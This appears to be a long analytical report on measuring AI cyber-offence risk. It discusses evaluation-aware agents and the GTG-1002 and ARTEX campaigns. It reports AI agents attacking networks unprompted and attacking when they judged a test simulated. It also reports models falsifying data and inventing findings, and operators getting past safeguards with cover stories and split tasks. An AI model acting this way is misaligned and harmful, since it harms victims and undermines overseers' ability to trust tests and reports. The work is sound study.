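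Models misdescribe why they act, which undermined Anthropic's first account of its own incidents and is also a problem for METR's interpretation. The messages between agents may be somewhat better evidence than their private reasoning, because agents used the messages to divide up the work, and misstating the goal would have misdirected the others. Even so, the 700 agents may not all have joined for the same reason, and some may have only followed instructions they found on the board.

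It is also unclear how far this motive extends beyond tests. A company's network has no benchmark scorer for an agent to investigate, but many companies measure their agents' work automatically. An agent that has learned to look for scoring software in tests might also look for a company's measuring software.

### Agents that suspect a test

Agents often have good reason to suspect that they are being tested, for example when they can tell that they are running on a safety institute's computers. For *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, published in April 2026, AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

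Suspicion can distort results in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks someone is grading it, and then behave worse in real use. It might also attack because it thinks nobody can be hurt, and behave better in real use. Let w be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, b its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and a its rate in the others. The tester observes only the mixture,

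r = wb + (1 − w)a,

but wants to know a, which is the better guide to how the model acts when it thinks the consequences are real.

Astra attacked in 12% of the runs where its prompt did not address internet use. If it suspected a test in half of those runs, its attack rate in the other half could be anywhere from 0% to 24%. If it suspected a test in 90% of them, its attack rate in the rest could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. AISI noted that Astra frequently recognised that its surroundings might be simulated, sometimes by correctly spotting mistakes, so the 12% is weak evidence about what it would do on the real internet.

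A low observed rate is more informative, up to a point. Let r be the observed rate of misbehaviour, w the share of runs in which the model suspects it is being tested, and a the rate of misbehaviour in the other runs. Misbehaviour in the runs where the model is suspicious can only add to the total, so a can't exceed r/(1 − w). Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Across Apollo's tests, the model's output expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at a higher one. If w was 50% in the falsification test, then a was at most about 0.34%, which would be reassuring.

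Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates it found were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, and noted that it had only three days for testing. The caution is sensible because a model's output may not reveal that it suspects a test. If Astra suspected a test in 99% of runs and mentioned it in half, the limit on *a* would be 17%.

Sorting the runs by what the model wrote about its surroundings does not establish how it would behave on a real network. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident in simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. But if a model decides to attack and then looks for a justification, it will state that its surroundings are simulated whenever it is about to attack, whether or not they are. The runs without such a statement would then look harmless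 even if the model would attack a real network.

Researchers don't have to rely on a model's account of what it believed if they control the evidence themselves, as AISI did when it edited Mythos 5's summary. They can then compare runs that differ only in how real the target appears. But a model that recognised the edited summary as an experiment might discount it, and AISI acknowledges that its models may act differently when they know they are in a simulation.

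The July incidents showed that models can't always tell simulated targets from real ones, so a model that attacks only targets it classifies as simulated can still cause harm. Suppose a model never attacks a network it classifies as real, attacks in 12% of runs when it classifies the network as simulated, and mistakes a real network for a simulation one time in five. In comparable situations, it would attack a real network about 2.4% of the time.

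## Two campaigns run by human operators: GTG-1002 and ARTEX

No one ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face and the GitHub developers. In criminal and espionage campaigns, a person chooses the victims and tells the agent to attack them, so the intent to do harm comes from the operator. Published reports describe two such campaigns in considerable detail. In 2025, attackers misused Anthropic's Claude for espionage. In late 2026, attackers carried out a wave of attacks with ARTEX, the framework that the Soongsil researchers ran against decoys. Both campaigns targeted working networks that had not been prepared for a benchmark, so they help show how closely test conditions match those an attacker faces.

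### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent. Over the next ten days, the company traced the extent of the operation, banned the accounts involved and alerted victims and the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

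The group built software that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Most of their tools were ordinary open-source programs, and they mainly developed ways to connect these to Claude.

People kept control of the main decisions, approving the move from scouting a network to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials on further machines, and the choice of data to take. Claude did most of the work in between. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and getting in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, it spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

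In one of the successful intrusions, Claude mapped the internal network and picked out the valuable systems without guidance. This is direct evidence that a 2025 model could navigate a real, unmapped network, but it doesn't show how often, because Anthropic does not explain the 25 or so failures. The operators may have lost interest, defenders may have stopped them, or Claude may have found no way in.

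Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Capability benchmarks tend to understate this problem, because a program rejects a wrong flag at once and the agent can try again. On a real network, trying a false password wastes time and may set off an alarm.

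### What outsiders can check

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. It bases this on the pace, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but it doesn't define the unit. Measured in time, the human share in the two examples would be about 3% to 5%, if short jobs had short reviews. Measured by the importance of the decisions, it would be much larger, because the operators approved each escalation. The estimate describes how the group divided the labour, so it doesn't show that Claude would have completed 80–90% of an attack without the operators.

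Anthropic also treats the request rate, which reached several operations per second, as proof that an autonomous model was at work. The rate proves automation, because a person can't type that fast, but ordinary scanning programs send requests even faster without using a model. Records of what Claude decided between requests would be better evidence, but Anthropic has published only a summary of the records it holds.

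The report names no victims, does not explain why it attributes the campaign to the Chinese state, and lists none of the network addresses or files that another security company would need to look for the same intruders. There are good reasons to protect victims and investigations, but the main claims still rest on the word of one company, which sells the model and recommends AI for defence in the same report. In the report's favour, a company that only wanted to advertise its model would have had little reason to disclose that the model invented findings or that a simple cover story got past its safeguards.

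If "a handful" means three to five, GTG-1002 broke into 10% to 17% of its targets. The true rate could be higher, because Anthropic sees only what attackers do with Claude. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access on to other teams, which may have worked without Claude.

When Anthropic announced the case, it also cited evaluations in which models' cyber capabilities had doubled in six months. One campaign can't confirm such a trend, because its results also depended on the group's software and choice of targets.

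### The spread of ARTEX

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026 for authorised penetration testing. According to *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026), an operator states a target and a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides the work among several agents. It has no model of its own and connects to whichever one the operator chooses.

Attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks. On 13 November the FBI warned that various groups had been using it since at least August against targets including banks, governments, hospitals, and defence and energy companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the developer denied any part in the attacks and took the code down in October. By then others had copied it, and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO is also in circulation.

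The security firm Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX control panel, 1,608 of them still publicly accessible in early November, according to Shivam. These numbers don't measure how many attackers use ARTEX, because the tool has lawful uses and one person can run several copies. Other copies are behind firewalls, where Check Point could not see them.

Some of the attackers wanted money. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that, in a separate case, South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records, carried out mostly with ARTEX. Check Point examined an operation against ten online services that dealt in Apple code-signing certificates,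 which developers use to distribute apps outside the App Store. The agents stole more than 300 certificates with their passwords, but only three passed Check Point's validation checks. The number of items an agent steals can therefore be a poor measure of what the attacker gains.

Two groups that analysts link to China also used ARTEX, apparently for espionage. Microsoft blames a group it calls Storm-0940 for an attack on customers of ConnectWise, whose cloud backup service had broad access to its clients' Microsoft 365 accounts. The security firm CrowdStrike reported a separate campaign by a group it calls Vapor Panda.

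### Conflicting counts of victims

News reports give very different totals for both campaigns, mostly because the totals count different things.

| Campaign | Number | What it counts | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 | Organisations the group targeted | CrowdStrike |
| Vapor Panda | About 140 | Breaches that are confirmed or have moderate-confidence evidence | CrowdStrike, speaking to CyberScoop |
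| Vapor Panda | 9 | Organisations with confirmed activity after the break-in | CrowdStrike |
| ConnectWise | More than 2,250 | Customer environments where the attackers tried to sign in | Microsoft |
| ConnectWise | Almost 1,000 | Environments with sign-in activity from the attackers' address | Huntress, about 17 October |
| ConnectWise | More than 300 | Environments where a sign-in succeeded | Huntress, about 17 October |
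| ConnectWise | 162 | Environments with confirmed unauthorised sign-ins | Huntress, by 16 October |

The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) explains why one count of victims is nine and another is 140. In its own report, CrowdStrike counted only the nine organisations where it had confirmed what the intruders did after getting in, such as installing a backdoor. CrowdStrike then told the news site CyberScoop that about 70% of the targets had either been confirmed as breached or showed signs of a breach, which gives the estimated total of 140. Madata's *Η κινεζική ομάδα Vapor Panda πίσω από κυβερνοεπιθέσεις σε υπουργεία Εξωτερικών* (2026) confuses targets with victims when it says that the group apparently breached about 200 organisations.

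Vapor Panda's success rate per target could therefore be anywhere from about 4.5% to 70%. The 70% figure may be right, but it would be too high if the moderate-confidence evidence included false claims of success by agents, like those Claude made during the GTG-1002 campaign.

Some press accounts say the FBI found that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants (separate customer environments). The FBI's public statement, quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), instead refers to "attempted authentication". Microsoft's original post also describes attempts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026). The figure therefore counts the tenants that the attackers tried to log in to, and doesn't show how many they entered.

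The figure of 162 comes from the security firm Huntress and was out of date within a day. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that Huntress then found activity in almost 1,000 tenants, with more than 300 successful sign-ins. The full number is still unknown. ConnectWise can't see into its customers' tenants, and Huntress warned that the stolen credential worked in every tenant that had approved the application, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026). Microsoft said a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean that the attackers read or took data.

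### What the operators contributed

Like benchmark designers, the operators in these campaigns gave the model a goal and permission to pursue it, but the permission was false. GTG-1002's claim to be doing defensive testing resembles the authorisation in AgentCyberRange's prompt, and a model may be unable to tell whether such a claim is true. Tests with such prompts are therefore a fairly realistic measure of what a model can do for a criminal who lies to it. They don't show whether the developer's safeguards would detect the lie. To find out, testers would have to leave the safeguards on and give the model an attack split into small, harmless-looking tasks, as GTG-1002 did.

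ARTEX also does little to stop operators from going beyond any permission they have. Shivam reports that CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU's institutions, noted that ARTEX's scope limits are only settings and instructions, which the software does not technically enforce.

The operators supplied information as well as intent. Transcripts from Vapor Panda's attacks contain directions in Chinese at decision points. In the attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a directory copied from the body's mail server in 2022 and a remote-access key from a 2024 leak, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The agent used the old authentication keys to read mailboxes, found connection settings in a sent message, and combined them with the leaked key to enter the internal network. CrowdStrike does not name the body,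 but Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* notes similarities with a foreign ministry breach that the head of Greece's cybersecurity authority has attributed to a known Chinese group.

An agent on Zero Energy started without credentials or inside knowledge. A real attacker may have years of stolen data about a target, so a model that fails on a range might still succeed for an operator who has the right data. The agent's success in the Greek case is also weaker evidence of its ability on an unmapped network than a success without prior data would be.

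Analysts disagree about how much skill an operator still needs. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks. The incident-response firm Arete, in *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*, concluded from an earlier AI-assisted campaign that AI improves efficiency at scale but does not replace technical skill. The published cases don't settle this, because Vapor Panda was already capable before it adopted ARTEX, and most reports on the criminal cases describe what the agents did in more detail than what the operators knew. A fair test would give the same tool to novices and experts and compare their results.

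### Cheap models with large budgets

Most of the attacker-run copies of ARTEX that analysts examined used DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI's explanation is that these models are reasonably capable, cost little, and showed no observable guardrails when the user described the work as penetration testing. They do not top cyber benchmarks, so a government that tested only the top scorers would have missed the models most of these attackers used.

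Cheap models make sense for an attacker who can afford to fail. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a breach is

c / p.

At AISI's prices for The Last Ones, a run with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19. If it succeeds more than about once in 240 attempts, it costs less per breach than an $85 run that succeeds three times in ten. This assumes that a failure costs the attacker only the price of the run and that there is always another target. An attacker who needs to breach a particular ministry and may have only one chance should still prefer the better model.

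The capability gap may also be small on ordinary targets. In the Soongsil experiments without a defence, ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash compromised 23% fewer CVE-Bench applications than Claude Opus 4.8 did. The comparison is rough, but an attacker could easily accept that drop for a model that costs far less.

Attackers also used more tokens than testers usually allow. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times AISI's limit for a whole run on The Last Ones. Much of this may have been rereading of the same notes. Even so, a low score under a test's token limit is weak evidence of what a cheap model can do when an attacker runs it for much longer.

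Some attackers also used stronger models. The attacker in the South Korean bank cases combined ARTEX with Claude Code, and Vapor Panda used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. An operator could use a cheap model for most of the work and an expensive one only for steps the cheap model can't complete. Benchmarks usually score one model at a time, so they don't measure what such a combination can do.

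### Noise and speed

The FBI says that ARTEX's traffic is noisy enough to trigger alerts but that its speed leaves defenders little time to respond. Microsoft reported "multiple instances" in which intrusions reached privileged access (administrator-level control) in under three hours. The FBI's alert drew on Microsoft's data, according to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026), so it does not independently confirm this figure. Microsoft also said that most of the targeting failed, so the figure applies only to some of the successful attacks, and nobody has published the typical time.

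Storm-0940's noisiest activity was password guessing between 10 and 14 October. More than 151,000 login attempts from its infrastructure targeted 327 accounts at eight organisations, and all of them failed. Account lockouts blocked almost 98% of the attempts. Microsoft's much-quoted rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute matches the peak of this guessing, although the company's summary applies it to the 2,250 tenants.

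The stolen ConnectWise credentials worked much better. With four of them, the attackers signed in more than 200 times in under four minutes. They first used the credentials on 15 October, and ConnectWise disabled the affected applications on 17 October, according to Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk*. A supplier that needs about two days to respond can't stop a sweep that takes minutes. The attackers also tried to keep their access after the response. In one customer's tenant, a ConnectWise application gave itself the highest administrator role and added passwords that would have stayed valid until 2028, before Huntress found them.

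It's unclear how much of this speed came from AI. Huntress noticed that the attackers went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which indicated "a script working from a target list". Anyone with the stolen credentials could have written such a script. Microsoft says that ARTEX sped up the scanning, password guessing and misuse of the applications' access, but has not published a comparison with an attack that used only scripts.

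Vapor Panda's campaign is better evidence of what agents add. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said a person typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Unlike a fixed script, ARTEX's agents also switched to another approach when one failed.

Attacks that use agents can take weeks. Kaspersky described a campaign against schools and universities that used a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI. The attackers broke in by hand and waited two weeks before installing the agent. Gaining control of domain administrator accounts then took another three to four days. A team that watched its alerts would have had time to step in. Meyers said that organisations with good visibility and round-the-clock monitoring can still detect these attacks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. His employer, CrowdStrike,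 sells that kind of monitoring, but Kaspersky's timeline supports his claim.

### Many targets and a low success rate

A benchmark assigns the model a target, but most attackers can choose their own and drop one that proves hard to breach. The FBI says that ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. Attackers also chose less protected machines inside a network. One Vapor Panda operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's detection software.

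Automation makes this choice more valuable. CrowdStrike's report, quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026), says that agents probably let one operator attack more targets at once than manual work would allow. If an attack succeeds against each of N targets with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach is

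P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

At a 5% success rate, an attacker with 60 targets has a 95% chance of at least one breach and would average three. At 1%, the attacker needs about 300 targets for the same chance, and at 0.1%, about 3,000. A group with 200 targets, like Vapor Panda, would need a 1.5% success rate to have that chance.

A benchmark could easily miss a danger of this size. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time and testers try it once on each of ten test networks. There is about a 60% chance that they will see no successes and report that the model failed on all ten. Yet an attacker who aimed the same model at 60 similar companies would almost certainly get into at least one, even though each company's own risk was only 5%.

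Real targets differ in strength, which helps the attacker further. If attacks succeed half the time against 6 of the 60 companies and never against the other 54, the average success rate is still 5%, but the chance of at least one breach rises to 98%. An attacker who could identify the six weak companies in advance would have the same 98% chance with a tenth of the work.

Shared weaknesses also change the calculation. Suppose all 60 companies rely on one supplier, and the attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into that supplier and through it into every customer. The chance of any breach is only 5%, but a breach affects all 60, so the average number of victims is still three. In the ConnectWise attack, a few stolen credentials similarly opened hundreds of tenants. Its 300 successes are therefore closer to one successful theft than to 300 separate demonstrations of skill. ConnectWise has not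 explained how the attackers got the credentials.

Trying the credentials on many tenants helps an attacker who will accept any victim, but that advantage disappears when the attacker wants particular ones. Huntress saw a separate wave of attempts against 16 tenants in fields such as national security, trade and critical minerals. All the attempts failed, mostly because the organisations didn't use ConnectWise.

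### Campaigns that nobody detected

Every campaign described here is public because someone noticed it. We can't infer from these campaigns how many others stayed hidden, and the known ones are probably not typical.

Each investigator had a limited view. Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude, but no developer sees the requests when an attacker runs an open-weight model on private machines. Check Point could read the databases of ten ARTEX installations because their owners had misconfigured them, so it learned most about careless operators. CrowdStrike relies partly on software installed on its customers' machines, which Vapor Panda's agents were instructed to avoid. The Greek government heard about the intrusions from CrowdStrike and might otherwise have found out much later or not at all.

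Investigators are more likely to catch noisy attacks, so the FBI's description of ARTEX as noisy may partly reflect which attacks get caught. The known campaigns are good evidence that a noisy attack can succeed, but not that most attacks that use AI are noisy.

Counts over time have the same weakness. CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks with AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month was over. Attacks may well have nearly tripled, but the counts would be the same if there were 225 attacks in each month and CrowdStrike detected 20% of them in September and 56% in October because its analysts had learned to recognise ARTEX. The total is no easier to estimate, since the 126 attacks observed in October could be 90% of 140 or 10% of 1,260.

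Records taken from an attacker's own system avoid part of this bias because they can include failed attacks and victims who never noticed. CrowdStrike used records from a single ARTEX controller to describe more than 200 targets. Agents' claims in such records still need checking with the organisations concerned, as with Amazon's sensor records. Operators who lose control of their records may also be less careful than most.

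The bias also limits what investigators can conclude about autonomy. Google's Rohit Nambiar said there was no evidence yet of hacking without a human in the loop, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. This fits both campaigns, in which people chose the targets and stepped in at important points. But investigators can only assess the attacks they have found, and an undetected autonomous attack would leave them with the same lack of evidence.

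## OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

A developer has to choose safeguards for a new model before anyone can count the attacks made with it, so it has to rely on tests. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capability, the first time it had given any model that rating. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability.

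A model qualifies as Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. The second is to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026),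 two days before the launch.

OpenAI needed much less evidence to say in August that it could not rule out Critical than to say in September that Astra met the threshold. The August statement required only that OpenAI lack a convincing argument that Astra was below the threshold, while the September one required evidence of what the model could do.

Taking precautions on the weaker claim can still be reasonable. Suppose precautions cost C and would prevent a loss of L if the model turned out to be Critical. If p is the probability that it is, the precautions are worthwhile when

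pL > C.

If a serious attack would do 50 times as much harm as the precautions, any probability above 2% justifies them. Nobody knows the real values, but a pause of a few weeks would do much less harm than a serious attack.

### Known flaws and recent flaws

OpenAI's first piece of evidence was GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the agent receives the vulnerable source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it, and must build a working exploit. Its score combines everything it achieves in five attempts, and it gets full marks if it runs code of its choice even once. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

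This score can't show that Astra meets the first condition, because the benchmark gives the agent a flaw that somebody else found. Astra may also have remembered some of the answers. OpenAI describes one task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different known flaw and used that one to run its own code, so OpenAI thinks the perfect score may be inflated.

To reduce the problem, it built a second set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. noze reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%.

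Part of the fall from 100% to 39% may come from the scoring, rather than from memory inflating the first score. There were 20 flaws, so the share that Astra exploited at least once would be a multiple of 5%. The 39.0% score must therefore be an average over repeated attempts or include partial credit. If Astra had a 39% chance per attempt on every flaw, and its attempts were independent, it would exploit about 92% of the flaws at least once in five attempts. If it always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, that share would stay at about 39%. Results for each flaw would show how much of the fall comes from the scoring.

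During this test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. These discoveries are better evidence for the first condition than either score, because nobody had told the model the flaws existed.

### A browser, an operating system and the word "hardened"

OpenAI's strongest evidence came from tests led by experts. OpenAI reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the machine.

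Two products may not count as "many", and the 20 recent flaws add little breadth because they are all in one JavaScript engine. Irregular's outside tests add more breadth. In those tests, Astra found a zero-day in a widely used open-source database that let it run code on the server, and the flaw was present in the latest release. It also found a zero-day in an up-to-date mobile device that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so neither finding counts as such an attack by its standard.

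Whether Astra meets the first condition therefore depends on what "hardened" and "many" mean, which the condition leaves vague. If "hardened" means a current product with its usual protections on, and "many" means several, there is good evidence that Astra meets it. If "hardened" means that the owner has switched on every available protection, OpenAI's browser and operating system may or may not qualify, and Irregular's results count against the rating.

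OpenAI's plain-language summary of the rating is also weaker than the condition, which requires the model to work "without human intervention". The summary says "without a person guiding each step". If an expert chose a promising component for the model, or restarted it after a dead end, its work could still fit the summary but would not meet the condition.

The evidence for the second condition was weaker in September. The condition requires a complete attack, and taking over a browser or gaining full control of one machine is only part of one. The closest evidence was Astra's success in 9 of Irregular's 10 long scenarios, but those are simulations. Better evidence came in December, when Astra broke into Zero Energy, although a router error had made that network easier to attack. OpenAI didn't need to show that the second condition was met, because either condition is enough for a Critical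 rating.

Neither condition covers intent or stealth. A model could meet both even if it attacked only when its user had permission, or if it set off alarms with every action.

### Why a developer may act on capability alone

The Critical rating describes Astra's ability to break into hardened systems, not how likely it is to cause harm. That likelihood also depends on who has access to the model, what they want to do with it, whether the safeguards work and how well the targets defend themselves. OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical because it judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk.

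OpenAI still had good reasons to act before it could estimate the likelihood of harm. Safeguards take weeks to build and test, so a developer that waits for evidence of misuse will have too little time to respond. The model could also do damage before release. OpenAI says serious harm could come from malicious users or from unauthorised actions by the model itself, and that the risk of unauthorised actions also exists during internal development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running in an internal test.

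Estimating likelihood requires other kinds of data, such as refusal rates. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a high refusal rate isn't enough to estimate likelihood, because attackers can retry. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 51% chance of at least one success in eight tries. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and watches for suspicious accounts, so the 51% figure doesn't estimate how often the whole system fails.

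OpenAI expects its safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security. The more a precaution hinders defenders, the more its justification depends on how likely the harm is, which a capability test doesn't measure.

### Frequency and consequence

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that researchers too often treat a capability score as a measure of risk. A standard risk assessment involves identifying a hazard and estimating its frequency and consequences. A benchmark's designers identify a hazard when they choose a task. The score helps with part of the frequency estimate, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. It doesn't show how many attackers will adopt the tool or how much damage they will do.

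A simple formula separates the parts. If attackers make N attempts, each succeeds with probability p, and a success causes an average loss of L, then

expected harm = N × p × L.

A benchmark gives a rough estimate of how often a model's attacks succeed under test conditions. Suppose a restricted model succeeds 60% of the time and attackers use it 50 times, while a free model succeeds 10% of the time and attackers use it 1,000 times. The restricted model produces 30 breaches and the free one 100, so ranking them by score would wrongly place the restricted model as the greater threat. The popularity of cheap models among ARTEX users suggests this can happen.

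Lukošiūtė and Swanda, both at Cisco, propose factors for estimating the missing parts. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that cuts costs, allows more attacks at once, requires little skill or helps them evade defences. The consequences depend on who adopts it and whether it enables new kinds of attack or brings in new attackers.

They tested the approach by assessing chatbots as assistants for hackers, using 100 realistic technical questions. Three models available at the time answered at least 90% of the questions and got 33% to 55% right. They still rated the risk as only moderate, because the help sped up known techniques and was of little use to complete beginners.

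Their discussion of phishing shows how hard such predictions are. AI-written phishing emails seem to satisfy every adoption factor, so someone applying the factors in 2022 would have predicted a surge. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another count of attacks fell sharply when a free domain-name service closed, so the scammers' main constraint was probably not writing the emails. The factors also have no weights, so two analysts could agree on all of them and still disagree about the risk.

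Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge the objection that broad testing serves as an early warning, because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous. They reply that researchers have limited time and must choose what to test. The objection is stronger for a developer than for a researcher, because a developer that guesses wrong about adoption has already released the model. They also warn that the risk would rise considerably if open-source tools for automating attacks became available, and ARTEX is one such tool.

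The average loss, L, is just as uncertain. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of what strategists expected. He thinks the main limit has been a shortage of human experts, which he expects AI to ease. If he is right, past losses are a poor guide to future ones.

### Which steps become cheaper

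CSIS suggests calling a skill dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Google DeepMind had already built a test programme around a similar idea. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) ask which resource-intensive steps of an attack require fewer resources with AI.

They started with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had catalogued, and chose a set of typical attacks, including phishing and zero-day attacks. They compare this set to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation. For each attack, they looked for the steps that took people the most time, effort and expertise, or that were hardest to repeat on many targets. They then designed 50 new challenges around those steps.

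Suppose an attacker spends $60,000 on finding and exploiting a flaw, $30,000 on evading detection and $10,000 on everything else. If AI cuts the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw by 90%, the total falls from $100,000 to $46,000. Evasion then accounts for about 65% of the total, and further progress in exploitation can save at most another $6,000. On these invented figures, Irregular's finding that Astra improved at exploitation but not at evasion would mean that the cost of evasion now limits how cheap attacks can become.

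Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind tried the challenges on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, now long out of date, which solved 12 of the 50. It solved 40% of the challenges on operational security, which included avoiding detection, but only 6.25% of those on exploiting flaws, the opposite of Astra's pattern in Irregular's tests. They attribute the higher score partly to the operational security tasks needing shorter sequences of error-free commands. Scores for different steps therefore depend on how hard the designers made each set of tasks, and can't be read directly as cost savings.

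The evasion tasks also show that knowing the defence can help an attacker evade it. With full information about a simple detection method, the model found a hidden string without being caught in 50% of attempts, compared with 5% with no information. For encrypting files, the rates were 44% and 10%. Against a more realistic security product, it succeeded in 10% of attempts whether it had full information or none. A stealth score is hard to interpret unless the testers report what the model knew about the defences.

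The framework makes capability results more useful to defenders, but it still relies on assumptions about attackers. The recorded attempts come from people Google could identify, and they involve earlier models. An attack that only AI makes possible would not be in the set. Rodriguez and colleagues must also assume that making a step easier leads to more attacks. It may not if something else limits the attackers, as the phishing figures suggest.

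### RAND's two studies

Measuring what people achieve with a model avoids some of this guesswork. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial run at the research organisation RAND, at AISI's request, from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, attempted three complete attack chains. Only half had AI tools, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

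AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. On the easiest chain, it raised the rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The model refused requests from half of the participants who had AI.

AI may have had an effect even though the result was not significant. With 40 novices in each group, and success rates of 48% with AI and 30% without, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would have run from about −3 to +39 percentage points. A trial of that size could easily miss a gain that mattered.

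In April 2026, the same team gave the challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, with simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. A person intervened in the agents' runs only to deal with hung processes.

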